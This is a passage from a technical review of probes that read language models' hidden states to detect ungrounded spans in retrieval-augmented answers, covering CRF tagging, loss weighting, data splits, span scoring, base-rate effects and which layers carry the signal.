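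Suppose the first of two tokens scores 2 for O, 1.5 for B and 0 for I, and the second scores 0 for O, 1 for B and 2 for I. Choosing each tag separately would give O then I. If the CRF scores the transition from O to I at −10 and every other transition at 0, then O–I totals −6, O–B totals 3 and B–I totals 3.5. The CRF picks B–I, so the second token's scores have changed the first token's tag from O to B. A ten-token answer has 59,049 possible tag sequences, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. At each token, it keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in each tag.

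Gupta and Buscaldi also tried adding an attention layer after the BiLSTM, and replacing the BiLSTM with BERT, a pretrained language model that uses context from both directions. The next section covers whether these changes improve detection.

When a CRF has to supply a score for each token, an easy mistake is to turn the scores $e_t(z)$ directly into probabilities, which ignores the table $A$. The correct probability of a tag at a token is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences with that tag at that position, which the forward–backward algorithm computes efficiently. Itkin found that this correction raised a CRF's AUROC by up to 17.9 points. His detector uses external features such as word overlap, but the same mistake is possible with hidden states.

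### Which probes can run while the model writes

A probe can run during generation if its score for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The score is available one step after the token is generated, because the model computes the token's hidden state while predicting the next token. A system could still highlight an error right away, or go back and rewrite the passage.

| Probe | What the score depends on | Can it run during generation? |
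|---|---|---|
| Linear, perceptron or attention-pooling token probe | Current and earlier tokens | Yes |
| Probe on the last prompt token | The prompt | Yes, but it cannot locate a span |
| Mean-pooled answer probe of Rathmayr and colleagues | All answer tokens | No |
| Two-pass probe of Furumai and colleagues | The finished answer, with and without documents | No |
| BiLSTM and CRF tagger of Gupta and Buscaldi | Earlier and later tokens | No |

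*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) describes a linear probe that runs in the same forward pass that generates the text. The probe detects false names, dates and citations, regardless of what the source documents say, but the same method works for ungrounded spans. The probe could also run on a second model that reads the text as it is generated, though this would take extra compute.

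In their limitations section, Gupta and Buscaldi restrict their method to finished text because the many hidden states take up too much memory, though they also describe it as identifying span boundaries in real time. More memory alone would not allow real-time use, because the BiLSTM also runs from right to left and needs the end of the answer.

### Fitting the weights

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the loss

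$\mathcal{L} = -\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big[\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$

where $y_i$ is the token's label and $p_i$ is the probe's score. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary loss that CH-Wang and colleagues use. They stop training once the validation result has failed to improve for ten passes through the data. Rathmayr and colleagues add a penalty on large weights.

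Ungrounded tokens are rare, so an unweighted probe can achieve a low loss by giving nearly every token a low score. Itkin and Furumai and colleagues counter this by setting the weight $\alpha$ to the number of grounded tokens divided by the number of ungrounded ones. In RAGTruth, 5.6% of words are ungrounded, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 17. Onset tokens are much rarer. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test set of Mistral-7B answers from RAGTruth, 57 of 11,914 tokens are onsets, or one for every 208 other tokens. They tuned the onset weight for each dataset, from 20 to 300.

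Weighting also changes what the scores mean. If a token's true probability of being positive is $p$, the score that minimizes the weighted loss is

$\dfrac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + 1 - p}$

With $\alpha = 208$, a token that has a 2% chance of being an onset gets a score of 0.81. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every token more likely than average to be an onset, and most of the flags could be false alarms. Anyone who wants to show the scores to users as probabilities has to undo the weighting first.

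The CRF's loss is computed over whole sequences, so Gupta and Buscaldi add a weighted token-level loss. Without it, the CRF learned to tag nearly every token O on their sparsest data.

The loss can also allow for labels that cover more words than the error does. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine the token loss with a loss on the highest score in each annotated span:

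$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$

BCE is the loss for a single item, and $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an annotated entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so by the end the probe only has to give one token in a false entity a high score. This would suit the ultrasound answer, where seven supported words are labeled "ungrounded". But Obeso and colleagues also annotate correct entities, whereas RAGTruth marks only errors. If $\omega$ reached 1 on RAGTruth, the loss would include no grounded text, and a probe could minimize it by flagging everything. Using this loss on RAGTruth would therefore require adding grounded spans, such as sentences without errors.

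### Keeping each document on one side of the split

Researchers test a probe on answers held out of training. CH-Wang and colleagues use 70% of their data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The test is fair only if the held-out answers come from different documents than the training answers.

RAGTruth has six answers to every prompt, one from each generator. If a random 20% of all answers went into the test set, each test answer would have a 99.97% chance of sharing its documents with at least one training answer. Answers to the same prompt share names and topics, and may share errors too. If several models say without support that the same restaurant delivers, a probe can learn that answers about that restaurant tend to be ungrounded.

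Assigning each prompt, with all its answers, to either the training set or the test set avoids testing the probe on prompts it saw in training. RAGTruth's official split seems to do this, since its test set has 2,700 answers, six for each of 450 prompts. HalluRAG needs to be split by question, because each question appears in two prompts.

Rathmayr and colleagues measured how much sharing documents between training and test data affects their probe's score on a generator left out of training. When the training data still included the same prompts, answered by the other five generators, average AUROC was 0.002 to 0.004 higher than for a probe trained on all six. When they also removed those prompts, it was 0.003 lower. The effect of shared documents is tiny for this heavily constrained linear probe, but a larger probe could memorize more.

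Everything else that is fitted or chosen should also come from the training or validation data, including the means for z-scoring, the projection, the layer and the threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues report that they chose the width of their projection on the test set. The chosen width beat the next-best one by at most 0.007 AUROC.

CH-Wang and colleagues set the thresholds for several of the rival methods to maximize F1 on validation data. Parchiev and colleagues tuned their threshold on the training data, which is risky if the probe has overfitted, because its scores on that data are more extreme than its scores on new answers. Rathmayr and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5.

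### From flagged tokens to a span score

The usual way to turn flagged tokens into spans is to join adjacent ones. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instead forms spans with a separate probe, which predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the one before it. Another probe then classifies the whole entity.

The example below has ten tokens, and the true span is tokens 4 to 6. The raw scores are invented, except for token 5's score of 0.79, which comes from the three-number hidden state.

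| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Raw score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed score | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the raw scores flag tokens 5 to 7 and token 9. Two of the four flagged tokens are ungrounded, so token precision is 1/2. The probe finds two of the three ungrounded tokens, so recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.57.

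Token F1 gives long spans more weight than short ones. CH-Wang and colleagues wanted each span to count equally, with partial credit for overlap. If $A$ is the set of annotated spans and $P$ the set of predicted spans, their recall and precision are

$r = \dfrac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}\dfrac{|s\cap\bigcup P|}{|s|}, \qquad p = \dfrac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\hat{s}\in P}\dfrac{|\hat{s}\cap\bigcup A|}{|\hat{s}|}$

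where $\bigcup P$ is the set of all tokens in predicted spans and $\bigcup A$ is the set of all tokens in annotated ones. The only annotated span has two of its three tokens covered, so $r = 2/3$. Of the predicted spans, 5–7 is two-thirds correct and the single token 9 is entirely wrong, so $p$ is the average of 2/3 and 0, or 1/3. The partial-credit F1 is 0.44. It is lower than the token F1 because the false alarm is only one of four flagged tokens but one of two predicted spans.

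The rule for joining tokens also changes the scores, even when the probe stays the same. If the rule also bridged gaps of one token, the prediction would be a single span from 5 to 9. Token F1 would fall to 0.50, while partial-credit F1 would rise to 0.50.

*SOPO* (2026) calculates "span F1" differently, using the number of overlapping characters, which would give 0.57 here if all the tokens were equally long. Its scores are therefore not comparable with partial-credit scores from other papers.

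Furumai and colleagues smooth the scores to remove isolated false alarms, assuming that neighboring tokens usually have the same label. In their model, the label stays the same from one token to the next with probability $p_{\text{stay}}$ and changes with probability $1 - p_{\text{stay}}$. The forward–backward algorithm combines these probabilities with the raw scores. If the answer consisted only of tokens 8 to 10 and $p_{\text{stay}}$ were 0.9, the middle token would have a weight of 0.7 × 0.26 × 0.18 = 0.033 for "ungrounded" and 0.3 × 0.74 × 0.82 = 0.182 for "grounded". The last two factors in each product measure how well the neighbors fit that label. Dividing the "ungrounded" weight by the sum of both weights would lower the middle token's score from 0.70 to 0.15.

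It drops to 0.29 over all ten tokens (last row of the table). Only tokens 5 to 7 remain above 0.5, and both F1 scores rise to 0.67.

Smoothing can erase real errors in the same way. Furumai and colleagues set $p_{\text{stay}}$ to 0.993 for token-level detection, which corresponds to an average span of 143 tokens, whereas spans in RAGTruth average 9.4 words. With their setting, a token between two that are certainly grounded needs a raw score above 0.99995 for its smoothed score to exceed 0.5. Their reported measures depend only on how the tokens rank, so their results don't depend on a 0.5 threshold. But a system that used their setting with that threshold would almost certainly miss the "11" in the hurricane summary if the surrounding tokens scored near zero.

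## How well do probes find ungrounded tokens, sentences and answers?

CH-Wang and colleagues published some of the earliest scores for both answers and spans. They tested their probes on errors that Llama-2-13B made itself. The table shows the F1 of their best probe, which combines attention-pooling probes from all 80 sublayers, alongside the scores of a tuned coin flip and the outside expert. The span scores include partial credit.

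| | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Answers: expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Answers: best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Spans: tuned coin | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Spans: expert | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Spans: best probe | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions printed as examples are single sentences, so the answer-level scores on those two tasks are nearly sentence-level scores.

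The coin is a useful baseline because its score depends only on the base rate. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the items is ungrounded and the coin flags a share $q$ of them at random. Its precision is $\pi$ and its recall is $q$, so

$F_1 = \dfrac{2\pi q}{\pi + q}$

This score rises with $q$, so the best coin flags everything and gets $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. With 28% of summaries ungrounded, that gives 0.44, close to the 0.43 in the table.

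The same reasoning applies to spans. A baseline that flags every token has a recall of 1, so its F1 of 0.75 on dialogue implies a precision of 0.60. This means about 60% of the tokens in an average reply lie inside a marked span, and the probe's F1 of 0.81 is only a small improvement on flagging them all. For restaurant descriptions, the same calculation puts about 7% of tokens inside a marked span. The probe's F1 on that task is only 0.56, but it is much further above chance.

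The probe beat the expert on whole answers in every task, but on spans it did better only on summaries. The expert was 0.03 better on dialogue, and the two tied on restaurant descriptions.

CH-Wang and colleagues also found unsupported content easier to detect than contradicting content at every layer. However, answers with unsupported content were 1.8 times as common as those with contradicting content. This may account for part of the gap, since a higher base rate raises F1 even for random guesses.

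### Whole answers on RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their mean-pooled linear probes on 15,090 RAGTruth answers and tested them on 2,700 others. AUROC ranged only from 0.879 with the smallest observer, Qwen2.5-3B, to 0.894 with the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, which has nearly five times as many parameters. The test set combines three tasks and six generators, which raises these figures somewhat.

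Parchiev and colleagues used a different observer, Qwen3-4B, and scored each task separately. The ranges below cover four observers for Rathmayr and colleagues and three types of probe for Parchiev and colleagues.

| Task | Share of answers ungrounded | AUROC, Rathmayr and colleagues | AUROC, Parchiev and colleagues | F1, Parchiev and colleagues | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
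| Business overviews | 64% | 0.861–0.880 | 0.849–0.853 | 0.833–0.850 | 0.78 |
| Question answering | about 20% | 0.858–0.870 | 0.869–0.880 | 0.530–0.606 | about 0.34 |
| News summaries | about 20% | 0.770–0.838 | 0.765–0.828 | 0.485–0.572 | about 0.34 |

The two teams got similar AUROC scores even though they used different observers and probes. Both found summaries the hardest task, as did CH-Wang and colleagues.

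The probes' AUROC is almost the same on business overviews as on question answering. Their F1 is far higher on the overviews, mainly because most overviews contain an error, so flagging every one would already give an F1 of 0.78.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods with Llama-3.3-70B on 500 RAGTruth items and reported no signal. SAPLMA, an earlier probe that applies logistic regression to the last token's hidden state, had an AUROC of 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, averages the answer's hidden states at four upper layers and uses the differences between layers. It scored 0.47. They write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results also include 0.78 for a method that compares ten sampled answers and 0.39 for another probe.

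These results are hard to reconcile with the table above. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 answers, 80% of the items, and DRIFT's input has 49,164 numbers per answer, so overfitting is likely. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the same two probes reached 0.91 on HaluBench, a question-answering dataset of the same size.

The near-chance results could also come from a mismatch between answers and labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a test in which the model produces its response freely, but RAGTruth's human labels belong to answers that six other models wrote in 2023. They may have paired new answers with the old labels, in which case no method could have done much better than chance. Two other teams scored above 0.76 on every task with the full training set, so the near-chance results are weak evidence against probes in general.

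Some detectors that use only the text do as well as probes or better. On Rathmayr and colleagues' test answers, a fine-tuned span detector called LettuceDetect-large had an AUROC of 0.864 and an F1 of 0.792, while the highest F1 among the probes was 0.763. Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B itself as a judge, and it scored between 0.918 and 0.935 on the three tasks, higher than all their probes.

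### The same detector at different base rates

An AUROC near 0.9 leaves open how many of a detector's flags will be correct. If the detector has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the negative items, its precision is

$\text{precision} = \dfrac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$

Rarity lowers precision most for onset tokens. In Gupta and Buscaldi's test set of Mistral-7B answers from RAGTruth, 57 of the 11,914 tokens are onsets. Suppose a detector finds 80% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would correctly flag about 46 onsets and wrongly flag about 593 of the other 11,857 tokens, giving a precision of about 7%.

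This would be an excellent detector by most standards, with an AUROC of 0.96 if the scores of onsets and other tokens followed bell curves of equal width. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to other items from RAGTruth.

| Item to detect | Base rate | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers, all generators | 34.9% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
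| Ungrounded answers, GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Ungrounded words | 5.6% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Onset tokens, Mistral-7B | 0.48% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

For half its onset flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only one in every 260 other tokens.

Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe showed a similar drop between the first two rows, with an F1 of only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They advise setting a new threshold when the base rate differs from RAGTruth's, but for GPT-4 this probably wouldn't help much, because the probe doesn't rank GPT-4's answers well enough. Its AUROC on them was 0.811. If the probe's scores for grounded and ungrounded text follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC and a base rate of 9.3% limit F1 to about 0.40 at any threshold.

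The better a company's generator is, the more it will face this problem. When 9.3% of answers are ungrounded, even the hypothetical detector in the table would be wrong in nearly four in ten flags, and the people who check those flags may start to ignore them.

### Spans and onsets

Parchiev and colleagues tested span detection on the English part of PsiloQA, scoring every character. Their three probes had AUROCs of about 0.76 and F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.73. Flagging all the text would give an F1 score of 0.69, because about half the text in this dataset is ungrounded (53% by Itkin's count).

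Gupta and Buscaldi's best result has the same weakness. On PsiloQA answers from TinyLlama, their classifiers scored up to 0.80 on continuation tokens (every token in a span after the first). These tokens make up 57% of that test set, so flagging every token would score 0.73.

Their RAGTruth results are a better test because errors are rarer there. Continuations make up 5.2% of the tokens in Mistral-7B's answers and onsets 0.48%. The table shows how the classifiers performed using Mistral's own hidden states.

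| Classifier | Onset precision | Onset recall | Onset F1 | Onset PR-AUC | Continuation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.172 | 0.46 |
| BiLSTM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.42 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.172 | 0.39 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.221 | 0.40 |
| BERT and CRF | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.043 | 0.18 |

Even the weakest classifier scores well above the chance onset PR-AUC of 0.005, but the scores are too low for a system that has to mark where each error begins. Based on its precision and recall, the classifier with the best onset F1 flagged about 29 tokens and found about 12 of the 57 onsets. By the same calculation, the perceptron found about 15 onsets but flagged about 79 tokens.

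Adding a CRF raised precision and lowered recall, leaving F1 almost the same. The attention layer raised onset F1 by 0.03 to 0.04 on all three of Gupta and Buscaldi's datasets. Replacing the BiLSTM with BERT made little difference to F1 on the two PsiloQA datasets compared with the attention version, but on Mistral's answers it found only about 4 of the 57 onsets. Each classifier was trained only once, with one random seed, so a difference of three or four onsets could easily be luck. The drop with BERT is large enough to take seriously, and it suggests that a big classifier is a poor choice when onsets are so scarce.

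### Why scores fall from answers to spans to onsets

An answer-level probe can combine evidence from the whole answer, and it doesn't have to locate the error. In cross-validation on 5,000 training answers, Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe on the average of all the answer's hidden states had an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.803, depending on the observer. A probe on the second-to-last token alone scored between 0.632 and 0.703, even with its best layer. A token probe doesn't use that average, although attention may have brought some of the same information into the token's hidden state.

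Exact span boundaries affect the score more when the scored unit is smaller. In one summary, the annotators' span starts with "on April 18-19" and the detector's starts one word later, at "April". An answer-level score is unaffected. A score with partial credit loses a little recall for the missing word. An onset score counts both a missed onset at "on" and a false alarm at "April", just as it would if the detector had flagged an unrelated word.

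People also do worse on spans than on answers. In CH-Wang and colleagues' data, the expert's F1 fell by 0.15 on summaries, 0.05 on dialogue and 0.23 on restaurant descriptions. The probe's F1 fell more on every task, by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.34. Some of the probe's drop must therefore come from uncertain boundaries and stricter scoring, which affect any detector.

From continuations to onsets, rarity seems to be the main cause. Gupta and Buscaldi report both AUROC and F1 for a perceptron on PsiloQA answers from SmolLM2, another small model:

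| Token type | Base rate | AUROC | PR-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2.4% | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.35 |
| Continuation | 26.6% | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.49 |

The perceptron ranked onsets much better than continuations, but its F1 was lower on onsets because they are eleven times rarer. The better ranking fits Itkin's finding that a small observer's uncertainty rises at the first word of a span. But the probe could have learned to flag names and numbers, which may often be the first word of an error, instead of detecting missing support.

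The AUROC for continuations also suggests that most positive examples in token-level training come from the part of the span where the signal is weaker. If a system only needs to alert readers to where an answer goes wrong, it may be better to count any flag within a few words of the onset as correct, although none of the metrics above does exactly this.

### Does a nonlinear probe do better?

It is hard to tell from the published results whether a nonlinear probe's extra flexibility improves detection, because larger probes usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

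*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five probes on Llama-2-7B's answers to SQuAD v2, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama received each question with its passage, which doesn't always contain the answer. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether the passage supported each answer. The test set has 5,000 answers.

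| Probe | How it combines 32 layers and up to 96 tokens | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Averages over all layers and tokens | 0.744 |
| Layer-wise perceptron | Averages over tokens, then scores each layer | 0.807 |
| Cross-layer attention | Attends across layers at each token, then across tokens | 0.829 |
| Full transformer | Attends across every combination of layer and token | 0.849 |
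| Hierarchical transformer | Attends across tokens in each layer, then across layers | 0.858 |

Salehmohamed and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the signal is spread over layers and tokens, which may be right. The experiment can't show that nonlinearity helps, because all five probes are nonlinear and the larger ones also receive more information. The plain perceptron receives only an average over all 32 layers, which mixes useful layers with useless ones, so a linear probe on one good layer might have beaten it.

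Overfitting further complicates the comparison. On the probes' own training data, the perceptron had an AUROC of 0.953 and the hierarchical transformer 0.895. On new answers, AUROC fell by 0.209 for the perceptron, the smallest probe, but by only 0.037 for the hierarchical transformer, the best one. The perceptron might have done much better with a stronger penalty on its weights.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared classifiers on the same stored hidden states, taken from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. Logistic regression with a strong penalty had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer, and none of twelve more complex designs beat it. A perceptron with 256 units came within 0.002 of logistic regression's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

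The regularization penalty made more difference than the perceptron did. In a separate test on instruction-tuned models, increasing the penalty raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957. Comparing a carefully regularized perceptron with a poorly regularized linear probe could therefore falsely suggest that nonlinearity helps.

Lee and colleagues also looked at what the linear probe uses. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ be the average hidden state of the correct answers and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ that of the hallucinated ones. The simplest linear detector scores each answer along the direction between them, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$. This alone had an AUROC of 0.834. It ignores the fact that the numbers in a hidden state vary together, so that some of the difference along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is masked by variation unrelated to the label. Linear discriminant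 analysis corrects for this by using the direction

$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}$

where $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. With about 4,000 dimensions, $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ is hard to estimate, so they used a stabilized version. It raised AUROC to 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap to logistic regression without any nonlinearity.

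When they also removed $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, and they conclude that the difference in averages is necessary. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ makes the two averages equal, so a linear classifier has almost nothing to use, whatever else the hidden states contain. The perceptron did no better than logistic regression, which is better support for their view.

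It is unclear whether these results apply to answers written from documents. One of the three datasets, TruthfulQA, contains questions about common misconceptions and no documents. The other two, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, contain replies that should follow a supplied piece of knowledge, but the paper's setup section does not specify whether the model received that knowledge. Without it, the probe could not have compared the reply with its source.

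The answers were also prepared in advance, in pairs of one correct and one hallucinated answer. When Lee and colleagues tested the direction $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ from such pairs on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated itself, the AUROC was 0.477, so they limit their conclusions to paired examples. A linear probe may separate two prepared versions of an answer but not catch a model's own mistakes.

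In the studies that put documents in the prompt, the more flexible probes did not consistently do better. Parchiev and colleagues' decision trees beat their attention-pooling probe by 0.010 AUROC on RAGTruth's question-answering task, tied with it on business overviews and lost by 0.063 on summaries. In CH-Wang and colleagues' span tests, the best single-layer attention-pooling probe scored at most 0.02 higher in F1 than the best linear one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of nonlinearity, because the probes also combine tokens differently. A cleaner test would train a perceptron on the same averaged hidden states as Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe and tune the regularization penalty for both. Rathmayr and colleagues list the lack of a nonlinear probe among their study's limitations.

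## Which layers carry the signal?

A language model produces hidden states at every layer in a single pass, so researchers can train one probe per layer on the same answers and compare the scores. Most use this comparison, called a layer sweep, to choose a layer for their detector. A sweep alone can't establish where the model registers that a span is ungrounded, although many researchers also interpret the scores that way.

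### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually train every probe on the training data, pick the layer that does best on validation data, and run only that layer's probe on the test data. CH-Wang and colleagues do this with their 80 sublayer probes. Rathmayr and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. O'Neill and colleagues also test by cross-validation, choosing the layer within the training part of each fold.

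Picking the layer on the test data would inflate the score, because the winner is partly the layer that got lucky. Suppose $k$ layers are equally good, each measured AUROC has a standard error of $s$, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. The highest of the $k$ scores then overstates the true AUROC by about

$m_k\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, or about 2.16 for 40 layers. The errors should be strongly correlated because all the probes score the same answers. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.007, about right for Rathmayr and colleagues' 2,700 test answers, the overstatement is 0.005. GPT-4's part of that test set has only 42 ungrounded answers, so $s$ is roughly 0.04 and the overstatement would be 0.027.

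Rathmayr and colleagues measured a related effect on a detector that averages their probe's score with LettuceDetect's. They picked the best of 84 combinations of observer and averaging weight on a random half of the test set, then scored it on the other half. Across 400 such splits, the score on the first half was too high by 0.002 AUROC and 0.007 F1.

Validation data removes this bias, but the choice of layer can still depend partly on luck. CH-Wang and colleagues' validation set for dialogue has only about 92 replies, so chance could easily reverse the ranking of two neighboring layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which probes models that call software tools, has a sensible rule for this. It takes the earliest layer within 0.2 percentage points of the best validation accuracy, repeats the choice with five random seeds, and reports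 the median layer and the range. An early layer also saves computation, since an observer can stop at the layer the probe uses.

### Where detection peaks

Layer positions are easier to compare across models as fractions of depth. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, CH-Wang and colleagues' probes reached 95% of their peak F1 by layer 4 (10% of depth). Scores rose gradually until layers 10 to 20 (25% to 50%), then declined on dialogue and restaurant descriptions. On news summaries, they rose again from layer 30 and peaked at the end of the network. Both contradicting and unsupported content were generally easiest to detect between layers 10 and 20.

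The 95% figure overstates how much signal a layer carries, because a layer with no information still gets an F1 above zero. On dialogue, the best single-layer probe scored 0.93 and the tuned coin scored 0.79, so an uninformative layer would already reach 85% of the peak. A dialogue probe at 95% of the peak has only two-thirds of the best probe's advantage over the coin. That share is 75% for restaurant descriptions and 88% for summaries.

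O'Neill and colleagues found that their probe worked well across a wide range of layers. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, its F1 on news summaries reached 0.98 by layer 17 of 42 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. They also report that the best layer tends to be deeper in larger models, but larger models usually have more layers, so a higher layer number can be at the same fraction of depth. With GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, the probe reached an F1 of 0.78 at layer 11.

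Their second dataset, ContraTales, contains short stories whose last sentence may contradict what came before, such as a bald character going for a haircut. Gemma-2-9B's best layers scored 0.70 on it, and the 27B model's best layers scored 0.84. If half the stories contain a contradiction, as the paired design suggests, flagging every story would score 0.67. The 9B model barely beats that baseline, so its curve provides little evidence about which layers detect contradictions.

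Rathmayr and colleagues' mean-pooled probes worked best just past the middle layer in three observers and exactly at the middle layer in the fourth. Using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. But they tested only the upper half of each network, in seven steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was the lowest they tested, so a lower one might have done better.

Xiong and colleagues covered the full depth of four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3-8B, on the three RAGTruth tasks. They first passed the hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts each state into a long list of features, most of them zero. Detection peaked around the middle layers for summaries and question answering, which supports Rathmayr and colleagues' choice. For business overviews, it varied little between layers. Each layer needs its own autoencoder, so some of the differences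 between layers could come from the quality of the autoencoders.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) reports peaks from 18% to 86% of depth, and as low as 12% in the breakdown by task. However, the feature it uses measures how strongly each attention head in an observer model attends to the source, so it may peak at a different depth from a probe on hidden states.

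In question-answering studies beyond RAG, probes also tend to work best on the middle or later layers. *HaluNet* (2025) compares the early, middle and late thirds of two models on three datasets. The middle third had the highest average AUROC in five of the six combinations, but its lead over the early third was at most 0.043. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the median best layer was at 68% to 89% of depth, depending on the model and the token.

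| Study | What the detector uses | Layers compared | Depth of the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Sublayer outputs, pooled over the answer | All | 25–50%, but the end for news summaries |
| O'Neill and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Residual stream at the final full stop | All | Plateau from 40% to 88% on news |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Hidden states averaged over the answer | Upper half | 50–58% |
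| Xiong and colleagues | Highest value of each autoencoder feature | Full depth | Middle for two tasks, nearly flat for one |
| Singh and colleagues | Attention to the source | All | 12–86%, depending on task and model |
| *HaluNet* | Hidden states in question answering | Three bands | Usually the middle third |

The depths in the table depend on the task as well as the model. In Singh and colleagues' results, question answering peaks at 67% or deeper in all five models. Business overviews peak at 43% in the 3B version of Llama-3 but at 12% in the 8B version. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger model needs fewer layers because it has more attention heads per layer. But Xiong and colleagues found a nearly flat curve on this task. When a curve is that flat, small random differences determine which layer scores highest, so two similar models can have peaks far apart.

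It is also unclear how to use the best layer in one model to choose a layer in another. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* recommends counting back from the final layer. For the position before the answer, its median best layers are 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in models with 28, 36 and 64 layers. Rathmayr and colleagues' best layers are 12 to 20 layers from the end, so on their data a fraction of depth is more stable across models. But their seven steps were coarse, and a new observer needs its own layer sweep in any case.

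### Attention and feed-forward outputs

CH-Wang and colleagues' probes on feed-forward outputs peaked at slightly deeper layers than their probes on attention outputs and performed slightly better. An ensemble of all the feed-forward probes also beat an ensemble of all the attention probes by a small but statistically significant margin.

The order of the sublayers may explain some of this. Attention comes first in each layer, so if it brings the article's "nine" to the answer's "11", the feed-forward sublayer is the first that can combine the two numbers nonlinearly. That could give feed-forward outputs a small advantage, but so could other factors, such as a general difference in what the two sublayers store.

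O'Neill and colleagues approached the question through attribution. They took the vector $\mathbf{m}$ that a sublayer adds to the residual stream and the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the probe's score with respect to that stream, and computed

$a = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{m}$

A positive $a$ means that the sublayer's output pushes the score toward "hallucinated". When $a$ was averaged over the last sentence of the 100 highest-scoring examples in each dataset, the largest contributions came from a few feed-forward sublayers in late layers.

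This is compatible with good detection in early layers, because attribution explains the score of one probe at one layer, while a sweep trains a new probe at each layer. Sublayers above the probe have zero gradient, so the "late" layers that attribution identifies can be no later than the probe's own layer.

The feature importances in Singh and colleagues' random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, are weak evidence of whether the attention or feed-forward sublayers contain more information. Attention to the source and the entropy of attention together account for over 88% of the importance, but these two signals have a value for every head in every layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers of 28 heads, that makes 1,568 of the 1,647 features, or 95%. The feed-forward sublayers contribute only one number per layer, the length of their output vector.

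### Which tokens the probe uses

The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer in Rathmayr and colleagues' sweep. The table gives cross-validated AUROC on their 5,000 training answers, with each single-token probe at its own best layer.

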